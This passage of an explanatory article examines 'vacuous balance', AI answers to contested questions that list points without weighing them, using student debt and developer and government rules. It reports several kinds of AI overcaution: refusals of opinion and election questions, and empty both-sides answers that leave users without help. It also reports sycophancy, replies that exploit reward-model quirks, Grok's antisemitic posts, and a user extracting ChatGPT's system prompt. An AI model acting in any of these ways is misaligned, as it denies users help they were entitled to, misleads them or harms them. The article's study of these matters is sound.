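# Vacuous balance: AI answers to moral and policy questions that list considerations and take no position

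## What vacuous balance is, and how it differs from honest uncertainty

Vacuous balance is a fault in how AI chat systems answer questions about what people ought to do. When a user asks whether a law is just, or whether to report a friend, the system lists points on each side, says that opinions differ, and takes no position. These systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text.

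Users ask AI models many different questions of this kind. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how six models give advice, opens by asking whether governments should cancel student debt, whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake, and which of two technical designs a small software team should build on. Student debt is a good example because economists have studied it closely and people still disagree about it. Suppose a user asks whether the United States government should cancel student debt.

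### One question, three replies

All three replies below are invented. The first is a bare list:

> Student debt cancellation is a complex and hotly debated issue. Supporters argue that it would relieve struggling borrowers, boost the economy and reduce inequality. Critics argue that it would cost a great deal, treat people who repaid their loans unfairly and do nothing about tuition fees. Ultimately, it depends on your values and priorities.

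A reply can also decline to choose and still be of use. This one shows informative balance:

> Much of this depends on who gains and who pays. Borrowers tend to earn more than other households but own much less, so the gains go mostly to the poor if you rank households by wealth, but are spread far more evenly if you rank them by income. The money has to come from higher taxes, lower spending or more public debt, and each burdens different people. If you mainly want to help low earners, relief tied to income fits better than cancellation for everyone. If you think the state should never have charged for college, a borrower's income matters less and the case for general cancellation is stronger. Either way, a one-off cancellation doesn't change the price of college.

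And a reply can give a verdict, an overall conclusion on the question asked:

> No, I would not cancel student debt for everyone. Full cancellation would give the highest-paid 10 percent of people as much as the lowest-paid 30 percent combined. Tying repayments to income costs less and sends more of the money to low earners. The strongest objection is that over a fifth of federal borrowers are now in default, and that one income-based plan, SAVE, has already ended. If Congress will not maintain such a plan, I would accept capped cancellation as second best.

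The bare list contains nothing false, but a user who had read one newspaper article on the subject would already know all of it. The closing line mentions values without naming any or explaining what would follow from holding one. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. The bare list includes considerations but doesn't weigh them or recommend an action.

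Listing considerations is also the easy part of answering a moral question. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria for moral dilemmas, then had another AI model check how many of the points in philosophers' criteria for the same cases were included. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered between 84% and 89%. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%. If a small old model does about as well as the leading ones, readers can learn very little about a model's reasoning from a long list of sensible points. Zhu and Lazar also argue that current models can weigh considerations, which would mean that giving only a list is more a habit than a limit on what they can do. They concede that their method could not test whether a model's recommendation follows from its weighing.

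### Facts and values in the same question

Whether to cancel student debt is a normative question, meaning that it asks what people ought to do or value rather than what is the case. It is also contested, meaning that informed and reasonable people disagree about it. Many normative questions are not contested, such as whether a shopkeeper may short-change a blind customer, and answers to them don't need to present both sides.

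*Advising or Convincing?* treats student debt as a question with no correct answer and so no accuracy to measure. That may be true of the question as a whole, but much of what goes into it can be right or wrong. *Student Debt Incidence*, from the Cleveland Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used 2019 household data and found that who benefits depends on how households are ranked. The poorest fifth of households hold most student debt when ranked by net worth, but not when ranked by income. They also no longer held most of it once the study added an estimate of future earnings, because some borrowers, such as newly qualified doctors, are deep in debt but likely to be well off for decades.

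Other parts of the dispute are also about evidence. The comparison between the top tenth and the bottom three tenths, which the verdict above relies on, comes from Catherine and Yannelis (2023), *The distributional effects of student loan forgiveness*. Part of their reasoning is that low earners would never have repaid in full. Chicago Booth's *Canceling All US Student Debt Would Mostly Benefit High Earners* (2020) reports that the lowest-earning tenth's debt was worth about 40% of its face value, so cancelling it gives them less than the balance suggests. The Roosevelt Institute's *Student Debt Cancellation Is Progressive* (2021) calls it a myth that cancellation favours the better-off. Hegji, Shohfi and Zota (2022), in *Federal Student Loan Debt Cancellation*, a briefing for the US Congress, write that cancelling up to $10,000 each would clear the federal debts of about 15 million of 45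 million borrowers, and that college prices might keep rising regardless. The default figure of 9.5 million people comes from McGreevy (2026), *Student loan default rates surge, 1 in 5 borrowers now in default*.

Data can't settle the other part of the question. Two households with the same means would get different treatment if only one of them had borrowed. Economists call the principle at stake horizontal equity, and how much it should count against helping people in difficulty is a matter of values. Most policy questions mix evidence and values in this way. A reply that treats the whole question as a matter of "your values" leaves out the part that evidence could help answer.

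### The definition, and four tests

An answer shows vacuous balance when it lists considerations on several sides but doesn't weigh them, rule anything out or say what the conclusion depends on. A reader can check for each of these omissions.

One test of a balanced reply is whether it rules anything out. The example of informative balance rules out the claim that a one-off cancellation will lower the price of college, whereas the bare list is compatible with every position anyone holds on student debt.

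The bare list mentions the cost of cancellation and the relief to borrowers but doesn't weigh one against the other. The verdict weighs the default rate against the share of the money that would go to high earners, and takes a side.

One test of honest uncertainty is whether a reply names the fact, value or missing detail that would change the answer. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test whether models can spot what further information a moral judgement needs. They warn that a model that always gives a verdict, however little information it has, would fail in real decisions. Even a two-line reply therefore passes if it asks the one question on which the case depends.

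One test for vacuous balance is whether an answer would read differently on another topic. Two replies from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, shown side by side in Ghafouri's (2023) summary of *AI in the Gray*, fail this test. One responds to a statement about trade protection, and the other addresses whether capitalism can end extreme poverty. Both begin with a disclaimer that an AI language model has no personal opinion to offer, then report that some people expect good economic effects and others expect bad ones. If the nouns were swapped, either reply would fit the other topic.

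This swapping test detects a symptom of vacuous balance, and it can wrongly flag a good answer that follows a template. The other three tests define the term. A reply that passes any one of them may still be thin or mistaken, but it is not vacuous.

Asking concrete questions about an answer is a more reliable way to identify vacuous balance than judging whether it seems empty. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people label model outputs for faults such as "empty rhetoric", meaning fluent wording that adds no substance. The raters hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

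Graders can also assess an answer's reasoning without taking sides on its conclusion. For *MoReBench*, the source of the dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar reused, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write grading criteria for 1,000 cases. The criteria cover whether an answer weighs considerations as well as lists them, and whether it makes clear the available paths and their implications. For 30 of the cases, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets received almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. Thirty cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that criteria can require weighing without requiring a particular verdict.

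The same study found something close to vacuous balance. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 met only 32% and 39% of the criteria for helping someone through the dilemma, compared with 68% for GPT-5. The two Claude models often produced detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. The figures come from the models' thinking traces, the working text a model writes before its reply, so they show a tendency but don't measure what users read.

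### Refusal, uncertainty and sycophancy

A refusal declines to engage with a question, while an abstention engages with it but reaches no verdict. The bare list and the example of informative balance are both abstentions, but only the bare list is vacuous, so the lack of a verdict can't be what makes it vacuous.

Honest uncertainty still gives the reader information, such as a rough estimate and the reasons it could be wrong. When the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for the US Congress, estimated that President Biden's student debt cancellation plan would cost about $400 billion, it called the figure highly uncertain. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, reported that this was because it is hard to predict how much borrowers would otherwise have repaid, and because economic conditions and loan terms may change. Forecasters call this kind of uncertainty calibrated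 when it matches the record, so that events they rate 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Answers to moral questions can't be checked against such a record. An AI model can still say which way it leans, how strongly, and which considerations are too closely balanced for it to go further. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares human and model choices about who should receive a transplant, treats indecision as a meaningful answer. People often held back when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models very rarely did, usually committing to one option. Models can therefore also go wrong by choosing firmly where a careful person would hesitate.

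Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or independent judgement to agree with or flatter the user. A sycophantic reply on student debt would change once the user mentioned having just paid off a loan, whereas a bare list of considerations would not. Weasel words, which Liang and colleagues define as vague qualifiers that dodge firm statements, are closer to vacuous balance, but they are a fault of single sentences. Vacuous balance can consist entirely of firm, specific sentences and still leave the user without an answer, because the fault lies in how the sentences fit together.

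### How developers make a chat model

Four stages or layers shape how a chat model responds to a contested question. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the first, pre-training. The model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of internet text, which exposes it to arguments from every side of most disputes. This stage doesn't determine whether it should offer an opinion.

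Fine-tuning then narrows the model's behaviour. Human reviewers rate possible replies to sample questions, and the model generalises from their ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot rate millions of replies, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people would rate higher. The reward model then scores the chat model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, including those that score well only because of quirks in the reward model.

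Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In 2023, OpenAI's guidance to its reviewers included the line "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Such documents have since become long and public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models towards the principles in the document, but that the models people use do not yet fully reflect them. A published rule is better evidence of what a company wants than of what its model does.

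The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Conitzer and Leben describe how Leben got ChatGPT to print its system prompt in December 2023. According to the prompt, the model was running in a phone app, so most of its replies should be a sentence or two unless the request called for reasoning or length. Such an instruction has nothing to do with politics or morals, but it could easily make a reply too short to weigh any considerations.

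### The change in ChatGPT's answers in 2023

In mid-December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a researcher gave it the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements that places people on a political map. It avoided a direct answer on only 4. Ghafouri, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Gray*, put the same statements to OpenAI's models in early May 2023. By then gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, was far more likely to give a stock reply that it had no opinions, often with a sentence for each side, even though the prompt told it to pick an option between strong disagreement and strong agreement. The team also tried some 2,800 questions from Kialo, a debating website, and plain yes-or-no answers became rarer with each successive model except text-davinci-003. Ghafouri and colleagues counted this as progress because they were looking for political bias, and a model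 that takes no side shows less of it openly.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found an even steeper drop in GPT-4, the stronger model at the time. It answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June. The drop is imperfect evidence of vacuous balance. The June reply they print is a refusal, which says only that an AI has no personal opinions and lists no considerations. GPT-4 also became much worse over those months at following simple formatting instructions, so part of the drop may come from ignoring the request to pick one option. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every question in both months, which is hard to reconcile with what Ghafouri and colleagues saw in May. The two teams used different questions and wording, which may fully explain the discrepancy, but neither team tested this.

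The timing also doesn't fit a simple account in which OpenAI wrote a rule and ChatGPT's behavior changed as a result. In February 2023, OpenAI published part of its reviewer guidelines, which advised that ChatGPT should offer other people's viewpoints on touchy subjects. Kopytoff (2023) noted in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the document was dated July 2022, with an update in December. Some version of the guidelines was therefore already in place when ChatGPT was still answering almost all of the Political Compass questions directly.

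## What developers and governments tell models to do

OpenAI's guidance has grown a great deal since those few lines for reviewers. In 2024 the company published the first version of its Model Spec. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed its defaults, which a model follows unless told otherwise, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. They included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI revised the spec in February 2025 and, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, embraced "intellectual freedom", the principle that AI should help people explore and debate even very challenging ideas. OpenAI therefore wanted models that would discuss anything and, by default, take no side.

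### OpenAI's objectivity rule in 2025

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI treats questions of fact, taste and morality differently. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on the best scientific evidence. If a user mentions liking anchovy ice cream, the model can chat about it and respect the user's taste. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally set out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for basic human rights, so the model should clearly say that genocide and slavery are wrong.

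Student debt fits none of these kinds neatly, because it mixes evidence with values. The closest guidance is a general instruction for topics on which people hold several views. The model should give the strongest arguments for each position, with attention that reflects how widely people accept the position and how well the evidence supports it. A model that followed this instruction closely could not give a bare list, because it would have to check whether cancellation favours high earners before giving that claim the same space as its opposite.

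OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an AI assistant's role should be to "assist humanity, not to shape it". The company concedes that the principle may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on matters some people consider morally wrong.

OpenAI also tells models not to be neutral when a question has a clear answer. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and OpenAI marks a reply beginning "This is a complex question" as a violation. If a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war and demands a yes or a no, the model should answer "Yes", and OpenAI marks a paragraph on the many factors to consider as a violation too. Under another rule, "No topic is off limits", OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an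 agenda in itself, because silence favours the status quo.

These warnings cover questions with an obvious answer and questions that a model might refuse. They don't cover empty replies to questions on which people really disagree, and OpenAI's own examples encourage such replies. One example is the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. The reply OpenAI approves lists revenue, public services and fairness on one side, and lower investment, weaker growth and capital flight on the other. It ends by saying that setting tax rates involves balancing revenue, economic impact and society's values.

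That reply meets the tests for vacuous balance. It gives no idea of how large the effects are or which ones the evidence supports, rules nothing out, and doesn't identify which fact or value should move readers to one side. In its note, OpenAI praises the reply for giving the benefits and then the counterarguments. The example is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's instruction to give arguments space according to their evidence.

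OpenAI's second example is better because its balance is informative. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved reply gives the advantages of each and then ties the choice to the user's needs, suggesting adoption for someone who wants to give a dog a home and a breeder for someone who needs a hypoallergenic or service dog. OpenAI rejects a reply that argues only for adoption, and objects to its moralising tone.

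OpenAI asks for the same restraint on personal questions. In one example, a user who is no longer sure about a partner asks whether to break up. The approved reply says that only the user can decide, then asks when things started to change. The rejected reply immediately says yes, arguing that asking the question means the relationship is over. OpenAI objects that this reply "Answers the question for the user". But the rejected verdicts in this example and the dog example are one-sided or rash, so neither shows how OpenAI would judge a careful verdict that gives reasons and acknowledges the strongest objection.

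OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the examples are meant both to clarify a distinction on hard requests and to demonstrate the style of reply the company wants. A reader who took the tax reply as a demonstration of style would conclude that OpenAI wants a two-sided list.

### Who can switch the rule off

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override its hard safety rules, but most other rules are defaults that users or developers (businesses or programmers who build products on the model) can change. A model can drop a weak default, such as one about tone, when the context suggests the user would prefer something else, but it should drop a strong default, such as objectivity, only when explicitly told to. OpenAI argues that strong defaults are a basis for trust and shouldn't drift "based on vibes", because requiring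 an explicit instruction keeps any change of standpoint visible.

Whoever gives the instruction knows about the change, but the person reading the reply may be someone else. In one example from the October 2025 version, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply is an unqualified no with a supporting argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction, but promises that in its own product, ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

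Users can also do a lot to change the default. They can ask for an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys, or say that taxes are bad and challenge the model to change their minds, and it should argue the case as well as it can. But they can't easily get the model's own conclusion. In one example, a user insists that the model must pick a side or the user will be punished. In the approved reply, the model flips an imaginary coin and answers yes, so the user gets an answer that doesn't reflect the model's judgement.

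### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

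According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI kept the objectivity rule as one of its "stronger defaults" while retiring most of its detailed guidance on style. Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A user who has been complaining about loan repayments should therefore get the same answer on loan cancellation as anyone else. This guards against sycophancy but does not address vacuous balance.

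Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the permission more broadly, saying that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective. The two descriptions differ on the questions most relevant here, those that ask for the model's own verdict. Constantin's wording covers a user who asks "Which side would you take?" Newsroom America's may cover only a user who has already chosen a perspective for the model to argue, such as the case against cancellation.

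The new material on human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec gives models more reason to be useful without deciding for people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against two failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least helpful when the user has failed to foresee something, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these where appropriate, for example when someone is about to send an angry email they may regret.

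That passage favours informative balance over a bare list when the question is about student debt. A user who supports cancellation to help the poor may not know that whether it appears to do so depends on whether households are ranked by income or by wealth. A model that mentions this helps the user without choosing for them. OpenAI does not apply this reasoning to political questions in that passage.

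Mowshowitz finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, so many considerations favor the same answer that the examples teach little about difficult cases. Contested questions are difficult cases almost by definition. If he is right, a model that learns from such examples will learn the principle of objectivity but get little guidance on how to weigh competing considerations.

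The revised Model Spec still describes behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the document is usually written zero to three months ahead of how its models behave. An empty answer from ChatGPT in December 2026 could therefore come from the rule, a failure to follow it, or training that predates the rule.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its governing document a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company explains its reasons at length and relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's October revision may have widened the difference.

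On political disputes, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. People in these jobs serve a divided public and mostly keep their opinions to themselves at work. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to offer balanced information on questions that are really contested, choose neutral words over loaded ones, and not volunteer its opinions on "hot-button issues". It has in mind questions like the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ or because the evidence is ambiguous. If a user asks directly, Claude can politely decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one.

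The constitution also holds Claude to a high standard of honesty. It says Claude should be diplomatically honest without being "dishonestly diplomatic", and should generally not be deliberately vague. It adds that even-handedness doesn't justify false balance or cowardice about uncomfortable truths. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should usually say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

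Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent about its overall opinion but requires it to be clear in the rest of its reply. Openly declining to give a view isn't vague, because the listener knows exactly what is missing. On student debt, Claude could say that it would rather not pick a side, and then state firmly what the evidence shows about who gains.

A model can easily meet the first requirement and break the second. The bare list on student debt meets the first because it reveals no opinion, but it is vague about facts on which economists have good evidence. Whether it is *deliberately* vague is harder to judge. A person who gives a vague answer to avoid an argument knows they are doing it, whereas a model may give one simply because training made such answers likely. A user who sees only the reply can't tell whether the vagueness was deliberate, and the reply is equally useless either way.

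A model that volunteers a clear and honest opinion on abortion commits the opposite breach, because it follows the requirement to speak plainly but ignores the requirement to be reticent.

Private decisions on publicly contested issues are harder. Suppose a woman lives where assisted dying is legal, and her father has asked for her support in seeking it. The ethics of assisted dying is a hot-button issue, but she is asking Claude about a decision in her own family. A model that treats her question as political will give her the arguments for and against legalisation, which she has probably heard. If it instead treats the question as a personal decision, it might ask what her father has said and whether anyone has treated his pain or depression, and then say what it would do. Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a civil servant suits political questions better than personal ones, and Claude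 has to judge which kind it is being asked.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on what a model should say about its own opinions. One reply that OpenAI approved in October 2025 was "I don't have any opinions on that", followed by an offer to present several perspectives. Anthropic lets Claude say that it has a view without revealing what it is, so users at least know that a balanced answer may be influenced by that view.

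### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's published approach to Gemini resembles OpenAI's default. Gemini should give a balanced range of views on political and other divisive subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. Google was stricter about elections, and from 2024 Gemini refused to answer many questions about elections and political figures. These refusals gave users even less information than a bare list of considerations would have.

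When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue, and it treated refusals as a fault to reduce. By Meta's count, the share of debated political and social questions that its models refused fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. The refusal rate would fall whether a model answered these questions well or replaced each refusal with a list of arguments.

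xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, pushed its model the other way for a short time. In July 2025 the published system prompt for Grok told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Microsoft has since joined the companies with a public rulebook, which Constantin dates to September 2026.

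### The US order on neutral AI

Governments influence these answers mainly as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). It does not tell companies what to offer the public, though a company may prefer to build one model for both the government and the public.

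On 11 December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The first principle requires models to be truthful when users want factual information or analysis, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate replies in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's replies unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

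That last condition allows more verdicts than the order's title suggests. A civil servant who asks a model which of two housing policies it would choose has prompted a judgement, so an answer need not breach the neutrality principle. A list of considerations with no conclusion wouldn't breach it either, since it favours no dogma, but it might breach the truth-seeking principle. If an official asks for an analysis of who gains from student debt cancellation and receives only "supporters argue" and "critics argue", the model has left out findings that were available. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, so it doesn't justify sounding uncertain about everything.

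The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies seeking these contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) adds that the information required depends on the seller's place in the supply chain, and that companies closer to the model's developer should generally have more to provide. Under the guidance, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A seller that must show low political bias but not useful analysis has a reason to prefer cautious models. No published evidence yet shows that the order has changed how any model answers.

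The rules took effect in stages, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies should also modify existing contracts so that the models comply. Crowell & Moring warned sellers that they could lose a contract if they failed to comply. The policy was still in force in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance requiring the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

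### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI published its measure of political bias in October 2025. The company wrote about 500 prompts with different political slants on 100 topics, from immigration to parenting. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes some as neutral and others as emotionally charged or deliberately provocative. Another AI model graded the replies for five faults.

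OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes five kinds of political bias. The first is language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes. The second is echoing and amplifying the user's slant, and the third is presenting political opinions as the model's own. The news site The Decoder summarises the other two as favouring one side on an ambiguous topic and rejecting a political question without justification.

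The table applies these five measures to the invented replies on student debt, assuming that the user asked a neutral question.

| Fault that OpenAI measures | Bare list | Reply with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | No fault | No fault |
| Amplifying the user's slant | No fault | No fault |
| Giving political opinions as the model's own | No fault | Fault |
| Favouring one side | No fault | Probable fault |
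| Refusing without good reason | No fault | No fault |

A model that answered every prompt with a bare list would therefore score close to perfect. The verdict would score lower, even though it includes the strongest objection and the conditions under which it would change. That is reasonable if the only aim is to detect partisanship, but it becomes a problem when a company treats the score as a measure of how well a model answers political questions.

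OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or mildly partisan prompts and showed moderate bias mainly on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts still produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap appeared smaller than with GPT-4o and o3. These figures don't measure whether the less biased replies were also more informative.

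Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares a model's replies to pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay on why the Democratic approach to health care is better and one on why the Republican approach is. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from formal essays to jokes. An AI grader judged whether the two replies showed equal quality and willingness, which is what Anthropic means by even-handedness. It also recorded how often a reply acknowledged opposing perspectives and how often the model refused.

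On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Gaps of a point or two among the leaders mean little, particularly because Anthropic chose the prompts and used one of its own models as the main grader. Llama 4 also refused 9% of the time, far more often than in Meta's own count, which shows how much such figures depend on the questions. The scores date from late 2025, and all of these models have since had successors.

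Comparing paired replies catches a fault that is hard to see in a single reply, such as three careful paragraphs for one party and a grudging sentence for the other. It is much worse at detecting empty answers. If a model gives both sides the same thin list, the replies match and look even-handed. The count of opposing perspectives would even favor the list, because it mentions the other side every time. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing perspectives in 46% of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, but these figures don't measure whether the model answered the opposing point or merely mentioned it.

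Anthropic's test does have one partial safeguard. Many of its prompts ask for a piece of work, such as a persuasive essay, so a strict grader could count a list of pros and cons as a failure to help. The safeguard doesn't apply when a user asks what the government should do, because a bare list then looks like an attempt at an answer.

The measures published by OpenAI and Anthropic do not include a score for weighing considerations, and a model can do well on them and still steer users towards one side. The *MoReBench* criteria suggest that adding such a score would not force a model to take sides. Either company could apply similar criteria to the replies it already collects, and a model would then lose points for only listing considerations.

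## The case for leaving the verdict to the user

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want their models, by default, not to share their own conclusions on contested political questions. A company might want this simply to avoid angering customers, but philosophers and computer scientists have also defended the policy for reasons that don't depend on how customers react.

### One adviser for a billion people

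When a newspaper columnist argues for cancelling student debt, other columnists can reply the next day. A chat model's answers are harder to contest because they reach people in private conversations. There are also far more of them. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story from December 2026. If ChatGPT's answers favoured cancellation whenever anyone asked, the same opinion and reasons could reach more people than any columnist has.

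This would be a problem even if the model were a fairly good judge. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, because individual mistakes largely cancel out (Condorcet's jury theorem, 1785). If they all copy a model that is also right 55% of the time, the majority will be right only 55% of the time. Moral questions may not have a right answer, but people who have all heard the same reasons could still be less likely to notice what those reasons leave out.

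*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes how this could reinforce itself. Models learn to produce typical text, people absorb it into their own speech and writing, and the range of language, perspectives and reasoning narrows.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though flattery should have pushed them apart. The effect was larger on tasks where the AI gave a greater share of opposing arguments. This seems to be partly because people with different starting beliefs learned something and moved towards the better choice. Withholding a verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that people's choices will stay varied, and some loss of variety is welcome.

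*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions the worry about relying on one system. It casts doubt on the claim that using a single algorithm for every decision of a certain type raises the risk of shutting the same people out of opportunities everywhere, and it finds that considerations of agency count both for and against the practice. Those are decisions about people rather than advice to them, so the comparison is loose. The argument from scale is stronger when people would be copying a conclusion than when they would be learning a fact.

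### A company has no mandate

Rivelli (2025) argues that a machine's moral premises have to come from a human decision, since facts alone don't settle what ought to be done. Even a machine that learned its ethics from data would need built-in assumptions about which patterns matter, and Rivelli regards choosing them as a value-laden decision for accountable people to make. On this view, a chat model's verdict on student debt cancellation is partly the verdict of the people who chose its assumptions. Voters can't remove the people who train a model the way they can remove a government whose policy on student debt they dislike.

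A company could not make these judgments well either. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) points out that no product designer can work out the correct moral stance on every issue in every country. His example is which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Emillie de Keulenaar found that language models answered this question differently in Armenian and Azerbaijani, which presumably nobody at an AI company had decided on. A widely used model will face huge numbers of disputes that its developers never thought about, so Stray concludes that the default way of answering has to be right.

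Newspapers endorse candidates without anyone's mandate, but their readers usually know the paper's politics and can choose another. Someone who uses a chatbot for tax forms and recipes, and then asks it about abortion, didn't choose it for its views on abortion. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that American companies have free speech rights too, but that doesn't make it wise to build an opinion into a general-purpose tool.

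In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, an idea they take from the study of conflict mediation. They would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than several rival sources, each trusted by a hostile camp. They think the public needs some widely used models that are neutral, but they don't claim that every AI should be. An openly partisan chatbot built by a campaign group would therefore be compatible with their argument, while a partisan ChatGPT would be hard to reconcile with it.

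### Disagreement among reasonable people

The American philosopher John Rawls held that people in a free society will always have different and often conflicting views, many of them reasonable. He called this reasonable pluralism and thought political theory had to accept it. In one sense of neutrality he described, the state should do nothing intended to favour any one "comprehensive doctrine", a person's whole view of life and of right and wrong.

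Better information wouldn't end disputes like the one over student debt, because they are partly about values. A model that gives a verdict has to rank those values, and reasonable people rank them differently.

Rawls was writing about the state, which, unlike a chatbot, can force people to obey it. Fisher and colleagues think the same principles apply to private actors such as AI developers. This is plausible only if a company's influence is in some way comparable to a state's, so the argument from Rawls depends on the argument from scale.

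Stray also argues that the people on each side of a dispute deserve equal respect, even if one side is wrong. "People are not their ideas", he writes. He compares the model to a mediator who takes both parties' accounts seriously without implying that they are equally correct.

A separate argument, from the theory of knowledge, concerns disagreement between equally capable people. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Many philosophers think both should become less confident, because neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. Others reply that the friend who reasoned correctly can remain confident. If the first group is right, the same applies to euthanasia, on which well-informed and careful people have disagreed for decades. A confident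 answer from a model would be justified only if there were reason to think the model a better judge than half of those people, and it has no record of moral successes to support that.

This argument supports giving a tentative verdict more clearly than it supports giving none. The friend who got $43 can still say "I make it $43, but let's check". A model could likewise say that it leans slightly towards legalisation but may well be wrong. A defender of giving no verdict at all has to appeal to something further, such as scale, legitimacy or the value of people thinking for themselves.

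### Making up one's own mind

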